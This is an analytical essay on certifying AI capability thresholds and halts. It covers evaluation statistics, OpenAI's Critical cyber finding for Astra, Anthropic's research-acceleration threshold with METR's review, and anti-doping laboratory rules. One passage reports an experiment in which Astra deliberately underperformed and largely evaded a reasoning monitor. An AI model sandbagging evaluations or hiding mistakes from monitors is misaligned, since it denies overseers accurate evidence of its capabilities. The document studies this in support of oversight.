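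Counting every run avoids both problems. If the rule requires five runs and halts training when three or more raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.9%, while the chance of catching the model that is over the limit rises to 94%. The parties must fix the number of runs in advance, because a tester who can add a sixth after seeing the first five can still influence the result.

These figures also assume that the runs are independent. Repeating the same tasks averages out random variation between a model's attempts, but it doesn't correct for errors in the human completion times or an unrepresentative choice of tasks. Much of the confidence interval around a time horizon comes from having few long tasks, so narrowing it requires new long tasks.

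Drug manufacturers have dealt with this problem for longer. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a federal court objected to retesting a failed batch until it passed. The company had to investigate the failure and couldn't treat a passing retest as proof that the first result was a laboratory error.

A halt agreement could borrow that approach. The developer could request a rerun by identifying a specific fault, such as a scoring bug, and somebody with no interest in the result would decide whether the fault was real. The certifier could refuse requests made only in the hope of a different number. Both results would stay on the record. Whether training continues in the meantime matters as much, because METR typically needs at least one or two weeks per model. If training continues, even a hopeless request gives the developer that much more time to train. If it stops, developers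 will mostly ask for reruns they expect to help them.

### What OpenAI's framework required for Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to settle a result of this kind for Astra, one of its unreleased models. It was working under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets "Critical" thresholds for both self-improvement and cybersecurity. A model can reach the cybersecurity threshold in two ways. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

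As with self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the halt can end once the company writes a standard. A separate provision requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, including for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

No test score settles whether a model has reached the threshold. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", but the determination also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, but it only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without it. The board can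 reverse the decision, but nobody outside the company can.

The drafters had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What OpenAI did

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. This finding is not one of the framework's three outcomes, though it is closest to a request for more research. OpenAI tightened security, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused only the internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new controls. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra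 model citing cyber capabilities*).

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but it linked that pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved another model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause came after the break-in and that the company used the time to secure its training systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down generally. At that point the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a looser reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had always promised to act if it "felt that model capabilities were outstripping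 the pace of safety and alignment".

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The announcement settled the question 11 weeks before the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

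The evidence for the finding was strong but did not match the threshold's wording exactly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the flaws, so it built a second test from newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then gave it a browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised without offering ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

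Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone arguing for "not reached" could have asked whether one browser and one operating system are "many" systems, and whether a handful of exploits covers "all severity levels". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which deserves some credit. By then, though, the finding was a fairly small setback, because OpenAI had restarted the run and considered the safeguards good enough for release.

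The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on those safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership determined that they were sufficient. OpenAI published supporting figures but no pass mark. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An April 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a required level of assurance, and so weren't much of a commitment. The lack of a pass mark for Astra supports that objection. Whether the halt provision ever stopped anything depends on whether the controls OpenAI introduced in August counted as a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself decided.

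### Who has to prove what

The Astra case falls between two possible burdens of proof. Under "stop if shown dangerous", OpenAI could have continued all its work on Astra until 1 September. Under "stop unless shown safe", it would have had to stop all of that work on 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI stopped only the parts it considered insufficiently protected.

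For a numerical trigger, the lower-end rule is a version of "stop if shown dangerous" and the upper-end rule a version of "stop unless shown safe". The rules differ most when the evidence is poor. If the test suite is saturated, the software breaks, or a developer delays giving access, nobody can show whether the model is over or under the limit. Training then continues under the lower-end rule but stops under the upper-end rule. Developers would therefore benefit from bad tests under the lower-end rule and have to pay for good ones under the upper-end rule.

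OpenAI already uses the stricter approach on a small scale. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is sensible for a single workload, which is cheap to pause and leaves logs to check. Stopping a company's largest training run costs far more, and proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving that an alarm was false.

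OpenAI applies the stricter burden to individual questions in its biology tests. On one set of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of them fully, and OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which was 90%. This adjustment is a good example of a decision rule because OpenAI had already used it in earlier system cards, although it probably overstates what the model knows.

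"Shown safe" is even harder to establish when a model can hide its abilities. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it hid anything in the real tests, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The framework's remedy is to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

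The main objection to "stop unless shown safe" is that it could stop almost everything. With the uncertainty in the invented example, a 40-hour limit becomes roughly 21 hours, and developers who agreed to 40 could fairly complain. A certifier could also keep asking for more evidence. Drafters who want training to stop at 21 hours should write that number and specify what evidence is enough.

They could also set a lower cutoff for a short pause than for a full halt, since an unnecessary pause does less harm. Suppose a missed halt is twice as bad as a false one. The cutoff for a full halt is then 33%, and the 34-hour model, at 31%, may continue. Now suppose a two-week pause for further testing does a tenth as much harm as a false halt, and the tests then give the right answer. The cutoff for a pause is about 5%, so the model should stop while testers gather more evidence. The drafters must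 also decide what happens if the two weeks pass without a clear result. Training should probably stay stopped, because a developer who could resume by default would have little reason to help the testers finish.

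## Certifying that a threshold was reached: Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic also had to interpret a threshold, this one based on how fast its models were improving. OpenAI's finding on Astra was about what one model could do. In the first ten days of November, people at Anthropic and METR variously wrote that the company might soon reach its threshold, had plausibly reached it by July, and had already reached it.

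### A doubling of the pace

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, took effect on 8 July. As Zinner explained in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic can reach the policy's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. It can build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" a doubling of its pace, meaning "as much progress in one year" as two years would bring at the baseline pace.

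For the baseline, Anthropic considers both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

An earlier version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the first.

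Cotra estimated that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double overall progress if training compute grew no faster than before. Better algorithms would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If those depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raised this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. By the same reasoning, without that last adjustment, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace by only 20% to 30%.

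Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

The decision does not trigger a halt. Anthropic plans to record critical development activity, use AI to watch for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, and test its models' alignment more systematically. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now lists the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Zinner quotes the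 company as saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In June, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The case therefore includes every step up to the certificate, but no halt follows. This probably made it easier for Anthropic to admit that it had reached the threshold.

### A missing answer counted as "no"

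In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people used Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the argument in May, it found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer to a question as a negative answer.

A single answer affects the result more in a small survey, and METR also criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which the doubling threshold is meant to detect.

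METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A certifier can make an error and still reach the right conclusion. METR caught this error because it looked at the survey results as well as the conclusion.

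### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report, so the company had revised the threshold as well as the evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products.

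In the public version of the report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low.

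In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

At 1.97 times the old pace, a year's work falls about 11 days short of two years of baseline progress. A certifier who compares 1.97 with the threshold of 2 will write "not reached", but one who first rounds to a single decimal place will write "reached". No measurement of research progress is accurate enough to make an 11-day difference meaningful.

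METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A yes-or-no certificate would have left out this uncertainty.

### What METR measured

The same day, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on its work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models,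 so they analysed Anthropic's records of how those models performed.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent slope as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.3. If the earlier slope had been 14.5, the rate would have exactly doubled.

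As with the 34-hour model, the threshold lies between the central estimate and the upper end of the interval. If the upper part of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has about a 40% chance of being over two. Under the cost rule for halts, stopping would be right if a missed halt were more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false one.

### Which assumptions move the estimate

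The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's other choices matter at least as much.

The estimate depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Public releases alone would therefore have suggested slower progress at the company. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

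Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed produces the widest range, from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well.

A simplified example shows why this assumption matters so much. Suppose a model solves every task that is easier than its own ability and no others, so its score is the share of tasks below that level. An early model scores 55%, up from its predecessor's 50%, and a later model scores 95%, up from 90%. If task difficulties follow a bell curve, the later gain represents 2.9 times as much extra ability as the earlier one. If they follow a logistic curve, which has more tasks at the extremes, it represents 3.7 times as much. The same scores therefore suggest a greater speedup under the logistic curve. The choice of curve matters most near the top of a benchmark, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's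 benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR also had to decide whether the data showed a faster trend or a single jump. The unreleased models made a faster trend look more likely. But dprkay redrew the published graph and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted quite well. With that slope, a jump worth about four and a half months of earlier progress would bring the year's total to the two years of progress that the policy's definition requires. The next year would fall short, and somebody would have to decide whether the company had ever doubled its pace.

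METR compared the recent pace with a baseline covering the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. The policy also refers to the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. If Anthropic's fastest stretch in that period was 10% faster than the average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.7.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

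METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra noted that it was surprisingly close to her own estimate of ten, though people are often bad at judging how much a tool helps them.

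nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still running after METR's report, proposed a different cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's pace showed no such change until late 2025, when it rose by a similar factor. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

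This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 fairly well. It is less clear whether the explanation accounts for the fast progress that continued through October 2026, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. The policy's standard is also low, since it requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible. Someone could find nostalgebraist's account more likely and still think the standard was met.

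The 80% estimate raises another problem. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen to 1.2 times the old rate. The actual pace is then only about 1.7 times what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, so it has doubled relative to the company's past but not relative to the present without AI. The policy mentions both comparisons, so a certifier would need to know which one determines whether the threshold was reached when they give different results.

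METR's findings did support the condition about further acceleration. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent it over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks too.

### What Anthropic let readers see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's documents without METR's agreement. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and forecasts for future models.

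METR wrote that this left the public relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers cannot check the 80% figure, but they can redraw the graph of benchmark scores, as dprkay did, and find the change of pace in Epoch AI's public index, as nostalgebraist did.

Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. It gave METR more access than METR had expected, but could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

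METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help readers judge METR's independence. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return still has a reason to soften its criticism, though METR was willing to criticise Anthropic in this case.

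### The prospectus and the system card

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and it said in the amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold.

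Cotra responded on 6 November. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She read the policy as having two main conditions, a doubled pace and a plausible link to AI, and thought METR's published findings satisfied both. Her reading seems reasonable if "around twice" is close enough to twice, though she gives little weight to METR's lower estimates.

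In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say it had now determined that it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

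| Date in 2026 | Who gave the answer | Had Anthropic reached the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | Not yet |
| 2 November | Anthropic, in its prospectus | It "may imminently" |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly, by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Yes |
| 9 November | Anthropic, in the system card | Mythos 5.2 had not |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in its prospectus | Yes, based on expectations |

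As Zinner pointed out, the last two answers are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But a halt clause that stops training when "a model" meets the threshold would have let Anthropic continue on 10 November, while a clause about the company's pace would have stopped it. A halt on 15 July, when METR thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold, would have come 118 days earlier. At double speed, the company would make nearly eight months' worth of progress at the old rate in that time.

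Allowing expectations to count is sensible because benchmark scores measure past research, so by the time they show that the pace of progress has doubled, researchers have been working at the faster pace for months. But Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A halt rule that copied "observe or expect" would have to specify how far ahead the certifier may look. Otherwise, any company that thinks AI will eventually double its pace of progress could already be over the limit.

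### Who measured, who judged and who signed

Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores and the internal figures. METR fitted the trends and chose the baseline period, which produced the 1.9. The 80% and the overall conclusion of "around twice" were METR's judgments, and the overall conclusion also relied on the redacted evidence.

Anthropic determined that the threshold had been reached, and METR certified nothing. The only public certificate Zinner found was the paragraph in the prospectus. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

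A prospectus is an unusual place for a safety finding, but US securities law requires a company's chief executive, chief financial officer and a majority of its directors to sign the registration statement that contains the prospectus. Investors can sue them if the statement is materially false. An expectation is harder to challenge than a measurement. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although leaving out important facts about its basis can make it misleading. The law protects investors, whose interests may differ from those of people exposed to the risks.

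Anthropic deserves some credit for how it handled the uncertainty. It gave an outside evaluator detailed internal data, and on 10 November it chose the more cautious answer even though its newest model had not met the threshold. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also announced a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company.

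Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote in a post, which Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, that AI was accelerating the company's work but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

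The second reason is serious. If the redacted pages explain which research methods produced the acceleration, publishing them could speed up the whole industry, which would work against the purpose of a threshold for dangerous acceleration. The commercial reason is weaker, because almost any evidence about a company's progress would be useful to its competitors.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. White also mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive had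 proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A regulator would need much of the evidence that Anthropic declined to give the committee to enforce such a limit.

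## Anti-doping laboratories under a strict-liability rule

Anthropic could withhold evidence from a parliamentary committee without breaking any rule, but athletes can't withhold samples as freely. Most international sports follow rules written by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), refusing to give a sample without a compelling reason is itself a violation. WADA can also take any stored sample and its data from a laboratory without notice, and nobody can challenge its reasons.

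The Code's central rule is strict liability. If a laboratory finds a banned substance in an athlete's sample, the athlete has committed a violation. For most substances, any reported quantity is enough. Intention and carelessness affect the length of the ban, but not whether there was a violation. In individual sports, if a test at a competition finds a violation, the athlete automatically loses her result there, including any medal.

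The strict-liability rule is about as close as sport comes to an automatic halt, but people still decide a good deal. WADA chooses the banned substances. It can list one that meets any two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it may harm the athlete's health, or its use violates "the spirit of sport". Athletes can't challenge the list. The new edition of the Code takes effect on 1 January 2027, but strict liability and most of the procedure are already in force.

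### From a urine sample to a ban

The athlete divides the urine between two numbered bottles, A and B, and seals both. The anti-doping organisation in charge of the case, such as a national agency or an international federation, chooses the laboratory. For this type of violation, it must choose one that WADA has accredited or approved. The laboratory opens only the A bottle at first.

The laboratory can report a negative result, an adverse finding or an atypical finding. An atypical finding requires an investigation before anyone can call the result positive. For example, a trace of the drug clenbuterol might have come from contaminated meat.

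| Step | Who decides | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A sample | The laboratory | Whether the analysis meets WADA's criteria for reporting the substance |
| First review | The anti-doping organisation | Whether a medical exemption or an obvious procedural fault explains the finding |
| Provisional suspension | The anti-doping organisation | Whether the substance is one that requires immediate suspension |
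| B sample | The laboratory | Whether the second analysis confirms the first |
| Charge | The anti-doping organisation | Whether to pursue the case |
| Hearing | A panel independent of that organisation | Whether there was a violation, and how long the ban should be |
| Appeal | The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) | The same questions, heard afresh |

An athlete who needs a banned medicine can apply to her national agency for an exemption, or to her federation if she competes internationally. WADA can overturn the decision, and CAS can hear an appeal. Laboratories may ask about exemptions before they finish an analysis. According to WADA's *Lab Results CSV format import/update files*, the testing authority can confirm that a valid exemption exists and authorise the laboratory to report the substance as negative.

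For substances such as steroids, suspension starts when the anti-doping organisation notifies the athlete, before anyone opens the B sample. If the B sample doesn't confirm the A sample, the suspension ends. At the hearing, the organisation has to prove its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Both the athlete and WADA can appeal. On WADA's appeal, CAS (2016) set aside a ski federation panel's decision about the Norwegian skier Martin Johnsrud Sundby and suspended him for two months over an asthma drug.

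The standard ban for the most serious substances is four years. It falls to two if athletes show how the substance got into their bodies and that they didn't take it intentionally. The 2027 edition adds a three-year ban for athletes who can't disprove intention but can show how they took the substance and that it was unrelated to their sport. Strict liability therefore leaves the question of intention to the penalty stage, where panels have more room for judgment.

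### Salbutamol and its decision limit

Some substances have a decision limit, the concentration above which a laboratory reports an adverse finding. Salbutamol, an asthma drug, has one because athletes may inhale it in moderation. German Sport University Cologne's *S3 Beta-2 Agonists* gives the 2026 allowance as 1,600 micrograms in 24 hours, with no more than 600 in any eight hours. Laboratories can't measure how much an athlete inhaled, so they measure the concentration in urine, where the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre.

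WADA allows for a standard uncertainty of 100 at that level and adds a guard band in the athlete's favour:

1,000 + 1.645 × 100 ≈ 1,165

It rounds this up to a decision limit of 1,200. A laboratory that measures 1,150 therefore reports a negative result. If errors follow a bell curve, an athlete whose true concentration is exactly 1,000 will test above 1,200 about 2% of the time.

AI tests are much less precise than doping tests. The 34-hour result has a standard uncertainty of roughly a third. If developers had the same protection as athletes, the decision limit for a 40-hour threshold would be about 68 hours before rounding.

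The guard band also cannot correct a badly chosen threshold. Fitch (2019) traced the figure of 1,000 to a study that was not designed to set a threshold. At least 25 athletes had exceeded it, including some who had inhaled no more than the permitted daily dose but whose bodies processed the drug differently.

An athlete over the limit can try to prove that the reading came from permitted use by taking a permitted dose under supervision and showing that it produces a similar result. The cyclist Chris Froome's urine contained 2,000 nanograms of salbutamol per millilitre at a race in 2017, or about 1,430 after a correction for dehydration. Cycling's federation closed the case the next year, after WADA accepted that his result was consistent with permitted use and that a supervised study wasn't practicable in his case. WADA still had to judge whether to excuse him from the study, even though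 the threshold, the correction and the decision limit were all numerical.

### Challenging an accredited laboratory

The Code presumes that accredited laboratories followed WADA's laboratory standard. To rebut this, an athlete who disputes a result has to show that the laboratory probably departed from the standard and that the departure could reasonably have caused the finding. If she does, the anti-doping organisation has to prove that the departure didn't cause the finding.

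The Spanish cyclist Iñigo Landaluze won his doping case in 2006 because the same analyst had worked on both his A and B samples for testosterone, which the standard then prohibited. Cycling's federation had to prove that this breach hadn't caused the positive result, and CAS found that it had failed to do so. Landaluze didn't have to prove that the analyst had made a mistake.

Most breaches help athletes less. If an organisation mishandles personal data, WADA can take action against it, but the positive result stands. Under WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), an athlete can't rely on a breach of a laboratory requirement that WADA has dropped by the time of the hearing. Showing that the laboratory could have used a better method is no defence either, since the laboratory only has to follow WADA's standard.

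This presumption seems reasonable as long as somebody checks the laboratories, since otherwise it would mostly protect bad ones. WADA inspects the laboratories, sends them samples whose contents it knows, and can restrict or withdraw their accreditation.

The Code also presumes that decision limits are scientifically valid if WADA approved them after consulting scientists or if they have been peer-reviewed. Anyone who wants to contest a limit must notify WADA, which can join the case and ask CAS to appoint a scientific expert.

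WADA's rule for limits that change while a case is pending favors the athlete. If a new technical document lowers a limit, laboratories can't use the lower figure for samples collected before the document took effect. If it raises a limit, they have to use the higher figure as soon as WADA publishes it.

### The skier and the growth-hormone limits

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian skier with two Olympic gold medals, tested positive for growth hormone in January 2011. The International Ski Federation banned him for three years. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS, 2013) annulled the ban, although all four of his results were well above the limits.

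Growth hormone is difficult to test for because the body makes its own, and the amount in the blood can vary as much as 500-fold during a day. The test therefore compares different forms of the hormone. Injections contain only one form, so they raise its share. Laboratories measure the ratio with two sets of antibodies, called kits, and for a positive result the ratio has to exceed each kit's limit in both samples.

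| | Limit | Veerpalu's A sample | Veerpalu's B sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit 1 | 1.81 | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Kit 2 | 1.68 | 3.07 | 2.00 |

Veerpalu argued that officials had stored and transported his blood badly, and that hard training, altitude and his genes might have raised the ratio. CAS rejected all of these arguments and found the test itself reliable. The federation's experts had explained that handling delays would lower the ratio if they affected it at all, so a delay might hide doping but couldn't create a false positive.

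They objected to the limits. WADA had set them so that only one clean athlete in 10,000 should exceed them. It started with samples from about 300 athletes, but many contained too little hormone to use, and the results for African and Caucasian athletes differed too much to combine. WADA applied the higher limits, which came from the African men, to everybody. The limits were therefore based on 45 people for Kit 1 and 48 for Kit 2.

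Nobody can observe a one-in-10,000 event in 45 people. WADA had to fit a curve to the results and extend it far beyond them, so the choice of curve mattered a great deal. Suppose clean athletes' ratios average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two common curves, the lognormal and the gamma, can both match those figures:

| Share of clean athletes below the limit | Limit from the lognormal curve | Limit from the gamma curve |
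|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| 99.99% | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The two curves are almost identical where there are data, but an athlete with a ratio of 2.3 would test positive under one and negative under the other.

WADA had used the lognormal curve to set the limits and the gamma curve for two later studies meant to confirm them. The arbitrators thought the lognormal curve would have given significantly higher limits in the later studies. They accepted that it fitted those data badly, but didn't think this made the gamma curve safe to rely on. The federation's witnesses had at first said that WADA used the lognormal curve throughout, and corrected this only after a second round of written questions. The first of the later studies added only 38 usable samples for Kit 2. WADA had excluded some results as suspicious, and the arbitrators couldn't tell exactly which ones or whether it should have.

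CAS concluded that the federation hadn't proved the limits reliable, but it didn't find them wrong. It said that many factors suggested Veerpalu had taken the hormone, according to CTV News' *Olympic ski champion Andrus Veerpalu wins appeal on doping ban*. A year later, another panel gave the German cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz an eight-year ban for growth hormone, his second violation. CAS's *Cycling doping HGH eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz* explains that his case wasn't borderline and that the Veerpalu decision hadn't undermined the limits themselves.

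The decision looks right to me on the evidence the arbitrators had, because it is hard to estimate a rare event from 45 observations.

The outcome depended largely on the burden of proof, however. The arbitrators required the federation to prove that the limits were sound. The Code now presumes that they are once WADA has met the conditions on consultation or peer review, so a skier with the same test results would have a harder case today.

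### Reading the EPO test

Endurance athletes have used synthetic EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Manufacturers make it in animal cells, which attach slightly different sugars to the protein than human cells do. To detect it, laboratories place material from an athlete's urine on a gel and apply an electric field, which separates the molecules into bands. Natural and synthetic EPO form bands in different positions, and an analyst compares these with reference samples.

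A clear pattern is easy to read, but bands can be faint or smeared, and an athlete's own EPO can overlap with a small synthetic dose. Analysts can measure how dark each band is, but they must judge whether the whole pattern looks synthetic. WADA therefore requires a laboratory to get a second opinion from an outside expert before it reports EPO. In 2026, WADA also required a second opinion before a laboratory reports that an athlete has received somebody else's blood, because that finding also depends on interpreting a pattern.

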